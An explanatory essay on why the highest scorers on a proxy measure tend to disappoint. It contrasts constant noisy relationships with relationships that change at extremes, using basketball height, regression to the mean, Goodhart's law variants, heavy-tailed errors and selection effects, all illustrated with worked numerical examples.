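# Why the highest scorers on a proxy disappoint: constant relationships with noise versus relationships that change at extremes

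## Two explanations for the same disappointment

People often cannot measure what they care about, so they measure something that goes along with it. Basketball scouts use height to look for good players, and universities use exam marks to look for capable students. The quantity they select on is the *proxy*, and the quantity they care about is the *target*. A decent proxy works over most of its range but tends to disappoint at the very top, where the case with the highest proxy value usually doesn't have the highest target value. One standard explanation is that the relationship between proxy and target is imperfect everywhere and is no different at the top. The other is that the relationship changes at the top.

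Basketball has an example of each explanation. Height clearly helps. The average player in the National Basketball Association (NBA) stands around 6 ft 7 in, according to Gregory Lewis's LessWrong essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014). But the best player is seldom the tallest. The tallest player in the league is Tacko Fall, at 7 ft 6 in. When Philadelphia signed him in autumn 2026 to split his time between the team and its minor-league affiliate, he had not played an NBA game since 2021, according to Sports Illustrated's *The NBA’s Tallest Players of the 2026–27 Season* (2026). Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, who is not on that magazine's list of players over seven feet, won the Most Valuable Player award in May 2026 for the second year running. Victor Wembanyama, then the league's tallest player at 7 ft 4 in, came third in the vote, according to ESPN (2026). This is only a tendency, and it holds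 less clearly in some seasons. A quarter of the way through the 2026–27 season, The Ringer's *NBA First-Quarter Awards* (2026) had Wembanyama as the obvious choice for the award, and he would be the league's tallest player if Fall had not returned.

Robert Wadlow (1918–1940), the tallest person on record, reached 8 ft 11 in because of a disorder of the pituitary gland. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he could hardly have played basketball.

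The tallest people are not the best basketball players, but the reason can differ between the tallest NBA players and Wadlow. Gilgeous-Alexander can be better than Fall even if every extra inch is as useful at 7 ft 6 in as it is at 6 ft 6 in, because skill also depends on agility, coordination and much else, and the few men who are 7 ft 6 in are unlikely to include anyone outstanding in all of those too. Wadlow's case is different because the relationship between height and skill itself changes at his height. A scout who extended the relationship seen in ordinary players to 8 ft 11 in would have expected him to be the greatest player in history.

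### Correlation and regression to the mean

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means all the points lie on one rising line and 0 means no linear association. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely values spread around their average. In a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one SD of the average, and about one in forty lies more than two SDs above it.

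*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* uses the heights of parents and their children as an example. Suppose both groups average 68.2 inches, the SD is 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and the correlation is 0.5. The best straight-line prediction of a child's height then rises by 0.5 × 2.8 / 2 = 0.7 inches for each additional inch of the parents' height. For parents at 70.2 inches, the prediction is 68.2 + 0.7 × 2 = 69.6 inches.

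That figure, 69.6, is a *conditional mean*, the average target value (child's height) among cases with a given proxy value (parents' height). Plotting the conditional mean against every value of the proxy gives the regression curve, which in this example is a straight line. Individual children's heights scatter around the line, and each child's *residual* is their height minus the height the line gives for their parents. A child of these parents who grows to 72 inches has a residual of +2.4, and a sibling who grows to 68 has one of −1.6.

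The parents in the example are one SD above average, but their children are on average only half an SD above. This is *regression to the mean*: cases that are extreme on one of two imperfectly correlated measures are on average less extreme on the other. Francis Galton noticed it in the late 19th century, when he found that very tall parents had children who were tall but shorter than their parents (Leroy and Frongillo, 2026, *Time to Stop Focusing on Catch-Up Growth*).

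Regression toward the average runs in both directions. As *Regressive research* points out, short fathers tend to have taller sons, and short sons tend to have taller fathers. With the numbers above, children one SD over the average (71 inches) have parents who average 69.2 inches, again half an SD above average. The children's height did not affect their parents', so the pattern doesn't require a force that pulls the children back toward the average. Leroy and Frongillo give a simpler example, in which two people independently measure the same 200 children within minutes of each other. The 20 children who came out shortest for the first measurer will on average be a little taller in the second measurer's figures, because some of them got into the group through an error that made them look shorter than they are. Proxy and target here are the same heights measured twice, so no change in mechanism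 could account for the gap.

*Accurate Prediction of Children's Target Height from Their Mid-Parental Height* estimates that children's height, measured in SDs from the average, is about 0.79 times their parents', less a small constant. Two parents at the 3rd percentile should therefore expect children near the 6th, some 2 to 3 cm taller than themselves. The expected gap between parents and children is larger for very short and very tall parents than for parents of ordinary height. A single straight line produces this pattern, since any slope below 1 makes the gap widen with distance from the average, though the pattern is easy to mistake for a relationship that changes at the extremes.

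### Too much of a good thing

Lewis's essay presents the two explanations together, starting with examples of the disappointment. The players with the fastest tennis serves ever recorded were not the best players of their time. The highest earners tend to be very clever, but their cleverness is much less exceptional than their wealth, though Lewis concedes that this case is hard to judge because intelligence tests have ceilings.

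One possible explanation, which Lewis calls "too much of a good thing", is that the correlation holds over the whole population but reverses at the highest values. Great height may make a player less agile. Someone who works mainly on the serve may neglect the rest of the game. A very high IQ might increase the risk of mental illness, which could lower earnings.

Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common, but disputes how much they can explain. The same divergence appears almost everywhere that two things are correlated. The tallest people are not the heaviest, the smartest parents do not have the smartest children, and the fastest runners are not the best footballers. It would be odd if, in every such pair, too much of one trait harmed the other. One of Lewis's plots compares the speed of a baseball as it leaves the pitcher's hand with its speed as it crosses the plate. Air slows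 each pitch, and the fastest balls out of the hand are not quite the fastest at the plate, even though throwing a ball harder does not make it arrive more slowly.

Lewis's own explanation is that a correlation below 1 means that other factors matter too. To show that this is enough to explain the disappointment, Lewis imagines a world in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits matter equally, are independent of each other and are normally distributed. There are no trade-offs, and more intelligence always means more wealth on average. The richest person is still unlikely to be the cleverest, because there are few extremely clever people and most of them are about average in conscientiousness. The far larger group just below them in intelligence will include someone who is also exceptionally conscientious.

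This shows that divergence does not require a trade-off, but not that any particular case lacks one. If Lewis is right that trade-offs are common, many real cases must have both causes. Knowing that the fastest server is not the champion therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a player can overdo the serve, because the champion would probably be someone else with or without a trade-off.

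The two explanations lead to different bets. In Lewis's toy world, the higher proxy value is always the better bet, and Lewis concludes the same about basketball, favoring a player who is 6 ft 11 in over one who is 6 ft 4 in. If the relationship reverses at some height, the taller player is the worse bet among players above that height.

### Goodhart's law and its types

The same two explanations came up again in discussions of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, proposed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that this covers at least four mechanisms. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the target, like taking up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, other people game the proxy,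 like hopefuls who lie about their height. Both depend on somebody's interference, but the other two mechanisms can arise from selection alone.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the shortfall that arises because selecting on a proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the target. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the target plus random noise. A case with a very high proxy value then probably has both a high target value and positive noise, so its target value will be predictably lower than its proxy value. Garrabrant illustrates this with height as a proxy for basketball ability, noting that the best player of the day was only 6 ft 3 in and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant counts regression to the mean and Lewis's diverging tails as instances.

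*Extremal Goodhart* happens when a proxy fails because its extreme values occur in circumstances very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the correlation. Wadlow is one example. Another is the human taste for sugar, which tracked nutrition and survival in an ancestral environment where sugar was scarce but leads to ill health where sugar is plentiful.

When the error is only regressional, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway, because it is still better in expectation than the alternatives, even though it will be worse than it looks. For extremal error, the advice is to choose a high value, but not one so high that it leads to unfamiliar conditions. Someone who mistakes extremal error for regressional error will choose values that are too high, while someone who makes the opposite mistake will pass over the best candidates for no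 reason. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add that the regressional effect is unavoidable, since every inexact measure diverges from its target in the tail.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because their pictures look alike. In the comments under Garrabrant's post, one reader would have classed Lewis's diverging tails as extremal Goodhart, and asked whether extremal Goodhart was "just" a special case of regressional. The reader had noticed an ellipse in one picture and a circle, which is a kind of ellipse, in the other. Lewis draws a correlated cloud of points as an ellipse with a rounded tip, so that the point farthest to the right is not the highest. Garrabrant's abstract example of extremal failure starts from two correlated, normally distributed quantities and discards every point beyond some large fixed distance from the centre, which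 leaves a disc. Somebody then draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points also finds points with higher target values. With enough draws, however, the chosen point lies close to the boundary at the far end of the proxy axis, where the target value is only average.

Garrabrant replied that extremal is not a special case of regressional. Without the circular boundary, the highest scorers on the proxy still tend not to be the highest on the target, but a harder search only fails to find the best point. With the boundary, weak selection on the proxy yields a high target value and very strong selection yields a low one. The geometry supports this. The rightmost point of Lewis's ellipse lies on the regression line, so as more draws push the ellipse outward, the winner's expected target value keeps rising. The rightmost point of the disc has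 the average target value, however strong the correlation is inside the disc.

In the same reply, Garrabrant conceded that nobody can completely separate the two, because the regressional effect is always there. Some shortfall at the top is therefore expected even if the relationship stays constant, so a shortfall alone cannot show that the relationship has changed. Whether it has changed is the main question about any proxy whose highest scorers disappoint, and a useful way to investigate it is to compare those scorers with the regression line. Another comment in the thread describes Wadlow's basketball ability as well below what the line would have predicted from his height. One man below the line is only a large residual. Showing that the line no longer holds at the extreme takes many such cases, or independent knowledge of a mechanism like Wadlow's illness.

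## Divergence when the relationship is linear and constant

The *bivariate normal* distribution is the usual model for calculating how large a shortfall an unchanged relationship produces. In this model, proxy and target each follow a bell curve, and their scatter plot forms an elliptical cloud around a straight regression line. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the correlation r alone describes the whole relationship.

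### The basic calculation

For every case in such a distribution,

target = r × proxy + residual,

where the residuals average zero and are independent of the proxy. The conditional mean is therefore r times the proxy. The spread of the residuals follows from the variances (a variance is the square of an SD, and the variances of independent quantities add up). In these units the target has a variance of 1. The term r × proxy contributes r² of it, which leaves 1 − r² for the residual. The residual SD is therefore √(1 − r²), and it is the same at every proxy value.

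If r is 0.5, cases at +4 SD on the proxy average +2 SD on the target, with a residual SD of √0.75, or about 0.87. Roughly two thirds of them have target values between +1.1 and +2.9 SD. Only about one in a hundred also reaches +4 SD on the target, though that is about 330 times the rate in the whole population. Another one in a hundred is below average on the target.

When the proxy and the target are both measured in SDs from their means, the expected target falls short of the proxy score by (1 − r) times that score, where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.5, the expected shortfall is half an SD for cases at +1 on the proxy, one SD at +2 and two SDs at +4. The gap widens even though the slope is constant, as it does with the heights of parents and children. Each additional SD on the proxy adds half an SD to the expected target, at +4 as well as at +1.

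### Lewis's toy world in numbers

The same model applies to Lewis's imaginary world, where wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness. *Why the tails come apart* supposes that 10 people are at +4 SD in intelligence and about 500 are at +3 SD. If wealth is the sum of the two traits, average wealth is 4 in the +4 SD group and 3 in the +3 SD group, because conscientiousness averages 0 in both groups.

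How rich the richest person in each group is also depends on the group's size. The highest of 10 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, and the highest of 500 is about 3.04 SD above it, by the methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The richest of the 10 should therefore score about 5.5, and the richest of the 500 about 6.0. The richest person overall probably comes from the larger group, even though the smaller, cleverer group is richer on average.

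A reader of the essay made a similar comparison using basketball. One team consists of the ten best players among the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34, and the other of the ten best among the next 100,000 tallest. The reader estimated that the two teams would be about equally good. The first pool is about four inches taller on average, which roughly offsets the second pool being 100 times larger.

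Another reader worked backwards from the outcome. Suppose ability is the sum of height and agility, and someone has an exceptional total. That person is about two and a half times as likely to be above +2 SD on both traits as to be above +3 SD in height and +1 SD in agility. The best players therefore tend to be very good on several traits without being the best on any of them.

Lewis also gives a geometric version of the argument. Everyone's intelligence scores, measured from the average, are the coordinates of one vector in a space with one dimension per person. Their wealth gives a second vector in the same way. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is r. Lewis says it is R², the share of the target's variance that the proxy accounts for, but a commenter on the essay points out that R² is the square of the cosine.

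Lewis's worked example gives the wrong figures for an R² of 0.5. It uses an angle of 60 degrees, so a case at +4 SD on one measure is expected to be at only +2 SD on the other. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so those figures are for an r of 0.5, which is an R² of 0.25. With an R² of 0.5, r is about 0.71, the angle is 45 degrees, and the case should be at about +2.8 SD. This applies to the toy world, where each trait accounts for half the variance in wealth. The expected shortfall should therefore be about 1.2 SD instead of 2, but the rest of the argument stands.

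### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that the tails come apart may have any of these claims in mind:

- The top case on one measure is rarely the top case on the other.
- The top case on the proxy is less extreme on the target.
- Beyond some point, a higher proxy value means a lower target value.

If the proxy and the target have a constant linear relationship with a positive correlation below 1, the claims about rank and extremity are true in any large group, but the claim about a falling target is false.

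The chance that the same candidate ranks first on both measures depends heavily on the size of the group. With two candidates and a correlation of 0.5, whoever is ahead on one measure has a two-in-three chance of being ahead on the other. With a correlation of 0.25, simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put the chance at 58% among two candidates, 18% among ten and 11% among twenty. An even chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 among ten candidates and 0.91 among a hundred. For any correlation below 1, the chance falls toward zero as the group grows. So the tallest player not being the best doesn't show that height matters little, because in a large enough group that would happen even with a correlation of 0.9999.

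As the group grows, the highest scorer on the proxy becomes less likely to be the best case on the target, but its expected target value keeps rising. The highest proxy value in a group of 100 averages +2.5 SD, so with a correlation of 0.5 the highest scorer averages +1.25 SD on the target. In a group of 10,000, those averages are about +3.85 SD and +1.9 SD.

For the target to eventually fall as the proxy rises, the regression line would have to turn downward. With r at 0.5, a case at +4 SD on the proxy has about a two-in-three chance of having a higher target value than a case at +3 SD. The case with the lower proxy value has the higher target value the other third of the time, so it is easy to collect examples that look like a reversal.

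### Falling correlation above a cut-off

A more convincing false alarm comes from looking only at the top scorers. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores above a high mark on a test, then finds that scores barely predict performance among those hired. The employer might conclude that the test stops working at high scores. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, argue that researchers often make this mistake about experts. Prominent authors had claimed that differences in traits such as cognitive ability are unrelated to differences in skill among experts. Kell and Wai reply that studies often fail to find a relationship because their samples cover so little of the range.

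The correlation between a proxy and its target depends on how much of the target's variation goes along with the proxy and how much is residual. Keeping only cases above a cut-off narrows the range of proxy values but leaves the residuals as large as before. The regression line keeps the same slope, but the correlation weakens because the scatter around the line is now large relative to the differences in the target that the proxy predicts.

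The correlation weakens within any narrow range of proxy values, not only at the top. One of Lewis's readers suggests covering most of a scatter plot with paper, and notes that a narrow strip from the middle looks as shapeless as one from the end. When the correlation is 0.71 in the whole population, the bivariate normal model gives 0.38 within the top tenth of proxy values and 0.07 within the middle tenth. The correlation is lower in the middle tenth because the proxy values there are even closer together.

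Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy M as the sum of the target G and an error. They represent stronger selection by raising a threshold m and keeping only cases with M above it. They then track the correlation between M and G, and the average value of G, among the remaining cases.

In the simplest version, target and error are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1. Among cases where the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the correlation between proxy and target is approximately 1.41/m, and the average target is approximately m/2. As m rises, the correlation shrinks toward zero while the average target grows without limit. The average target is about half of m because target and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of a high proxy value.

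The correlation between M and G in the whole population is 0.71 here, the same as between intelligence and wealth in Lewis's toy world. The values below are exact for the bivariate normal model. The cut-off is in SDs of the proxy, and the target is in SDs of the target.

| Cut-off on the proxy | Correlation above the cut-off | Average target above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0 |
| Average | 0.52 | +0.56 |
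| +1 SD | 0.41 | +1.08 |
| +2 SD | 0.32 | +1.68 |
| +3 SD | 0.26 | +2.32 |
| +4 SD | 0.21 | +2.99 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern "benign" because selection keeps improving the target, even though the proxy becomes less informative about differences among the selected cases. They contrast it with a "weak" form, in which the average target never exceeds some level below its maximum, and a "strong" form, in which the average falls to the target's minimum. Their example of the strong form uses errors that are not normally distributed.

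The benign result can hold even when the error depends on the target. If the two are jointly normal, the correlation above the cut-off still goes to zero. The average target still rises if the target varies more than the error. Without that condition, an error that moves strongly against the target could make the proxy and the target negatively correlated even before any cut-off is applied.

### A dispute about prodigies

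A recent argument about elite performers involves all three claims. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers in sport, chess, music and science. They found that 82% of athletes who compete internationally as juniors never do so as seniors, and that 72% of senior internationals had not competed internationally as juniors. Of all the athletes who competed internationally at either level, nearly 90% did so at only one.

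A constant linear relationship can easily produce such turnover even when early success matters. In the bivariate normal model with a correlation of 0.6, only about 19% of the people in the top 1% on one measure are also in the top 1% on the other, so about 90% of the people in at least one of the groups are in only one. Early success is also a strong predictor in the review's own figures, where junior internationals have about 49 times other young athletes' odds of competing internationally as seniors.

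The review's other main finding, that among the best adults better performance goes with worse early performance, is harder to explain this way. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three over the past decade had peak Elo chess ratings 48 points higher on average than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. The comparison involves only 24 players, but Güllich and colleagues report the same pattern among athletes and Nobel laureates. They reject restricted range and regression to the mean as explanations because the association is negative.

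In the bivariate normal model, selecting people on adult performance alone weakens the correlation but never reverses it. If the correlation is 0.5 in the population, it is still +0.19 among people whose adult performance is more than 2 SD above average.

Selecting on both measures at once can instead produce a negative correlation. In the same population, if the elite includes only people more than 2 SD above average on the total of early and adult performance, the correlation between the two among its members is −0.49. Members with poor early records needed outstanding adult results to get in, and vice versa. One of Lewis's readers gives the example of maths and verbal scores on American college admission tests, which go together in the population but can be negatively correlated within a single school, because schools tend to admit students with similar totals.

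Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a critic of the review, Michel Nivard, who makes this kind of argument. He argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the association. In the normal model, this reversal requires early performance to affect who counts as elite in some way other than through adult performance. That is plausible, since many academies and national squads select on early results, and people they turn away may give up. How much of the reversal this selection explains depends on how strongly early results decided who stayed.

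### Choosing the highest and expecting less

*Goodhart Taxonomy* advises taking the highest scorer. If the relationship is linear and constant, and every option's proxy is equally reliable, this advice holds even where the correlation near the top is low. The chooser should also shrink the estimate of how good that option will be. If the proxy and target are both measured in SDs from their means, the estimate is the proxy score multiplied by their correlation, r. If the proxy is the target plus an independent error, the multiplier in the original units is the target's share of the proxy's variance, which is one half when the target and error have equal variance.

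People who don't shrink their estimates suffer what economists call the *winner's curse*. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and to overpay. Decision theorists call the same effect the *optimizer's curse* when one person picks the option that looks best out of several. *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists both as instances of regressional Goodhart.

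The effect occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten projects are all worth exactly $1 million, and the estimates of their value are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have an SD of $100,000. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be $154,000 too high, because the projects are worth the same and the highest estimate is therefore the one with the most favorable error.

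Shrinking can also change which option looks best if some proxies are more reliable than others. Suppose the true values of charities vary around zero with an SD of 1. One charity scores +2 on a careful evaluation, whose error has the same variance as the true values. Another scores +3 on a rough evaluation, whose error has three times that variance. The first estimate shrinks by half, to 1, and the second by three quarters, to 0.75, so the charity with the lower raw score is the better choice.

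An error that tends to be low where the target is high works in the opposite direction. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that the multiplier can then exceed 1, so the top scorers' target values are higher than their scores. An examiner who marks the strongest students down might produce this kind of error.

Someone who does not know the right multiplier can use a second measurement. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one proxy and then estimating the winner's value with another whose error is independent of the first proxy's error. The second estimate excludes the luck that helped the winner score highest on the first proxy. The second measurer of the 200 children provided such an estimate, and machine learning researchers get one when they test a finished model on data they set aside.

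*Why the tails come apart* applies the argument to choosing charities. Even a very good evaluation will probably fail to identify the best charity among many, but the donor doesn't know which of the others is better, so the top-rated one is still the best choice. Lewis thinks spreading donations may sometimes be justified, but that the main lesson is to be less confident. By contrast, an employer who insists on a candidate who comes first on every test will usually find nobody, and may turn away the best person available.

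## How a constant mechanism can produce a curve that bends

The donor comparing two charities knew how reliable each evaluation was and could shrink each score accordingly. Often nobody knows which measurements are unreliable. An extremely high score is then evidence that the measurement is unreliable, and past some point the expected value of the target can fall as the score rises, even though the same process produces every score.

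This sounds contradictory because people use "the relationship is constant" in three senses:

- *Constant mechanism*: the same process generates the proxy and the target in every case. The target always comes from one distribution, and the error always arises by one rule.
- *Constant slope*: the conditional mean is a single straight line over the whole range of the proxy.
- *Constant spread*: individual target values scatter around the conditional mean in the same way at every proxy value.

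All three hold in the bivariate normal model, so they are easy to treat as one. Elsewhere, some can hold while others fail, in almost any combination. For example, the slope can be constant even when the mechanism changes. If a courier sends parcels by van up to 200 km and by train beyond that, at the same cost per kilometre, the plot of cost against distance is a straight line.

### One bad scan in a hundred

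Suppose a university ranks applicants by a machine-marked test. The target is ability, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The score is ability plus an independent error with a mean of 0. The error is normally distributed with an SD of 1 for 99% of answer sheets, and with an SD of 10 for the other 1%, which the scanner misreads. Nobody can tell which sheets it misread.

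Ability and error vary equally among applicants whose sheets were scanned properly, so their expected ability is half their score. Among applicants whose sheets were misread, ability accounts for 1/101 of the variance in scores, so expected ability is only 1/101 of the score. The expected ability of everyone with a given score is the average of those two figures, weighted by the share of applicants with that score in each group.

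The weights depend heavily on the score. Proper scores have an SD of √2, or about 1.4, while misread scores have an SD of √101, or about 10. A score of 6 is therefore 4.2 SDs out for a proper scan but only 0.6 SDs out for a misread one. Among ten million applicants, about 35 with proper scans and 332 with misread sheets score within 0.05 of 6. The misread sheets started out outnumbered 99 to 1, and at this score they make up 91% of the cases. Expected ability is

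0.094 × 3 + 0.906 × 0.06 = 0.34.

At a score of 4, misread sheets are still only 6.7% of cases, and the same calculation gives 0.933 × 2 + 0.067 × 0.04 = 1.87.

| Score | Share of misread sheets at this score | Average ability at this score | Average ability above this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 1.87 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 | 0.27 |
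| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Average ability rises in an almost exactly straight line, with a slope of one half, up to a score of 3. It peaks at 1.90, at a score of about 4.3, and then falls sharply. At a score of 6, it is far below both the 3 predicted by extending that straight line and the 2 predicted by a line fitted to all the applicants, which would have a slope of one third.

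When a university admits everyone above a cut-off, the average quality of admitted applicants starts to fall sooner, because the group above 4 also contains the misread sheets with scores of 10 or 15. Average quality peaks at a cut-off of about 2.9 and falls beyond it.

The spread of ability also changes with the score. Among applicants who score 2, ability has an SD of 0.71. Among those who score 5, the SD is 1.46, because they form two overlapping clusters, one centred on an ability of 2.5 and the other near 0. Their average ability of 1.5 falls between the two centres.

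The advice to take the highest scorer therefore fails here, since an applicant who scored 4 is a much better choice than one who scored 6. The advice requires all the scores to be equally reliable, and before the test they seem to be, because every sheet has the same 1% chance of being misread. But once the scores are known, a 6 is more likely than a 4 to be a misreading.

### When errors leave the line straight

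In 1947 the statistician Dennis Lindley asked when a straight regression line stays straight if the measurements contain errors. William Cochran, in the Mathematical Centre's *Selected Statistical Papers 1* (1968), reports that it does so if and only if the distributions of the true values and the errors satisfy a certain relation. If the true values are normal, for example, the errors must be normal too. In *A regression problem* (1951), Lindley acknowledged a flaw in the earlier paper's solution to one special case, which Evelyn Fix had already corrected.

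The theorem implies that the scanner's curve has to bend, because ability is normally distributed but the mixture of small and large errors is not, even though each kind of error is normal by itself.

For a proxy that equals the target plus an independent error, Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose (2011), in *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation*, give the exact condition. Measure both quantities from their averages, and let γ be the target's variance divided by the error's. The condition uses the *characteristic function* of each quantity, which is the average of e^(iωX) for every number ω and which encodes the whole distribution of X. The conditional mean is a straight line exactly when

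φ_target(ω) = φ_error(ω)^γ for every ω.

The derivation is short. If the line has slope k, then target − k × proxy averages zero at every proxy value. It must therefore still average zero after multiplication by e^(iω × proxy), whatever ω is. Because target and error are independent, that average breaks up into the two characteristic functions and their derivatives, and setting it to zero gives

φ′_target / φ_target = γ × φ′_error / φ_error, with k = γ/(1 + γ).

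Integrating both sides gives the condition, which is simple to interpret when γ is a whole number. If the target has three times the error's variance, for example, it must have the same distribution as the sum of three independent draws of the error. If the variances are equal, the target and error must have the same distribution.

That last case does not require a normal distribution. Suppose a commuter changes buses once, and each wait follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10 minutes. The proxy is the total wait and the target is the wait for the first bus. By symmetry, the first wait averages half of the total, whatever the total is, so the slope is constant. But the spread grows with the total. If the total is 20 minutes, the first wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, and if the total is 80, anything from 0 to 80. Someone who assumed a constant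 spread would get every average right but, for long totals, badly underestimate how far individual first waits differ from the average.

The line in this example is also straight only because the two waits have the same average. If the second bus runs half as often, so that its wait averages 20 minutes, the expected first wait is 8.4 minutes for a total of 20 and 18.5 for a total of 80. It never exceeds 20 however long the total, so the curve flattens. If the second wait averages 5 minutes instead, the curve bends upward, and a total of 80 minutes implies a first wait of about 70. In each version, the mechanism is the same for every journey. Akyol and colleagues prove that, among distributions with finite variance, the line stays straight at more than one ratio of target to error variance only if the target and the error are both normal. When a non-normal target is measured more or less precisely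 than before, the curve can therefore be expected to change in shape as well as slope.

### Errors with heavy tails

The normal model and the scanner differ in how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains two theorems on how this difference affects selection above a rising cut-off. The paper is mainly about training language models, but the theorems apply to any proxy that is the sum of a target and an independent error.

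In the theorem on heavy-tailed errors, the average target among those selected returns to its value in the unselected population as selection becomes ever stricter. The theorem has three conditions besides independence. The target must have a finite average. The error must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the target's tail must be sufficiently thinner than the error's. As t grows, the chance that the target exceeds t, even when multiplied by t raised to some power greater than one, must become negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds t.

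A comparison of two candidates shows why selection stops working. One has a target value of 2, the other has a target value of 0, and both need a proxy above 10. The better candidate therefore needs an error above 8, and the worse one needs an error above 10. If errors are normal with an SD of 1, the better candidate is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If instead the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², the better candidate is only 56% more likely to pass, and only 4% more likely when the cut-off is 100. With errors like these, a fixed difference in the target matters less as the cut-off rises, and the candidates who pass become nearly the same mix as those who applied.

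The companion theorem covers errors whose tails are so thin that, at high cut-offs, raising the cut-off by one unit eliminates nearly all the remaining errors. If the target has no upper limit, its average among the selected cases then grows without bound as the cut-off rises.

The scanner's errors satisfy the conditions of this second theorem, because a mixture of two normal distributions still has thin tails eventually. Average ability must therefore rise again at some point. It bottoms out at about 0.08 near a score of 7.5, then climbs by 1/101 per point. It returns to its earlier peak at a score of about 190, which even a misread sheet would need an error of about 19 SDs to reach. An error's effect in the limit is therefore a poor guide to its effect at realistic cut-offs, where it can do much more damage or much less.

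El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) sort the possibilities by comparing tails, again for independent errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary of that work, a heavy-tailed target with a light-tailed error gives no Goodhart effect, and the proxy stays informative. A light-tailed target with a heavy-tailed error gives the weak form, which gets worse as the error's tail gets thicker. If both tails are heavy, the outcome depends on which is heavier. If both are light, the summary lists the benign form, in which the target keeps rising. The commuter example shows that this last result does not hold for everything usually called light-tailed. Exponential waits usually count as light-tailed, yet with the infrequent second bus the expected first wait never exceeds 20 minutes. Exponential errors have tails too thin for the first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and too thick for the second.

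With independent errors, hard selection on a positively related proxy can fail to raise the average target, but in these theorems it does not lower it. When the errors depend on the target, selection can lower the average. In the simplest version of an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the target follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error is 1 plus an exponential quantity whose average is one divided by the target. The average error is therefore 1.5 when the target is 2 and 101 when the target is 0.01, so the highest proxy values belong mostly to cases with a target near 0. Above a high proxy cut-off m, the average target is approximately 1/m, or 0.01 for a cut-off of 100, and it goes to zero as the cut-off rises.

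In this example, a thinner tail makes the result worse. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x² instead of 1/x, the average target among cases scoring above 100 is about 0.0001, because a case needs an even smaller target to have a fair chance of such a large error. The rule that heavier tails do more harm applies when the error is independent of the target. Otherwise, how the error depends on the target can matter more than how thick its tail is.

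### Luck that lasts and luck that doesn't

Management researchers have studied the same problem by asking whom to imitate. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated industries of 50 firms. Each firm's skill is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus luck. Luck is drawn once per firm, from the same distribution regardless of skill, and stays fixed. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

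When luck was normal, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is bell-shaped but very heavy-tailed, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly one half. Firms that had survived 100 rounds of selection were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. The formula behind the simulation implies that, with heavy-tailed luck, 67% of firms performing above 1 are skilled, but only 53% of those performing above 10 are. With normal luck and an SD of 1, the share is already 94% among firms performing above 3.

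Denrell and colleagues explain the fall by asking which firms drop out when the bar rises a little. Just above a bar of 10, an unskilled firm has luck just above 10, while a skilled firm has luck just above 9. How fast each group drops out depends on the *hazard* of the luck distribution at those two points, meaning the rate at which values just above a point occur among all the values beyond it. A normal distribution has a rising hazard, so unskilled survivors drop out faster and raising the bar increases the share of skilled firms. With the heavy-tailed luck, the hazard is about 0.11 at 9 and 0.10 at 10, so skilled survivors drop out slightly faster and each further rise of the bar lowers their share.

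They also prove that the share of skilled firms returns to one half if and only if luck is *long-tailed*. This means that if luck exceeds a very large value, it almost certainly exceeds that value by any fixed extra amount too. Log-normal and Pareto distributions, which researchers often use to model incomes and firm sizes, have this property.

The result depends on luck being permanent. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the t-distribution. A firm that survives 100 periods of new luck has passed 100 separate tests, and the early ones were informative because their thresholds were moderate. A firm with permanent luck has in effect passed a single test with a very high threshold, which can fail to pick out skilled firms.

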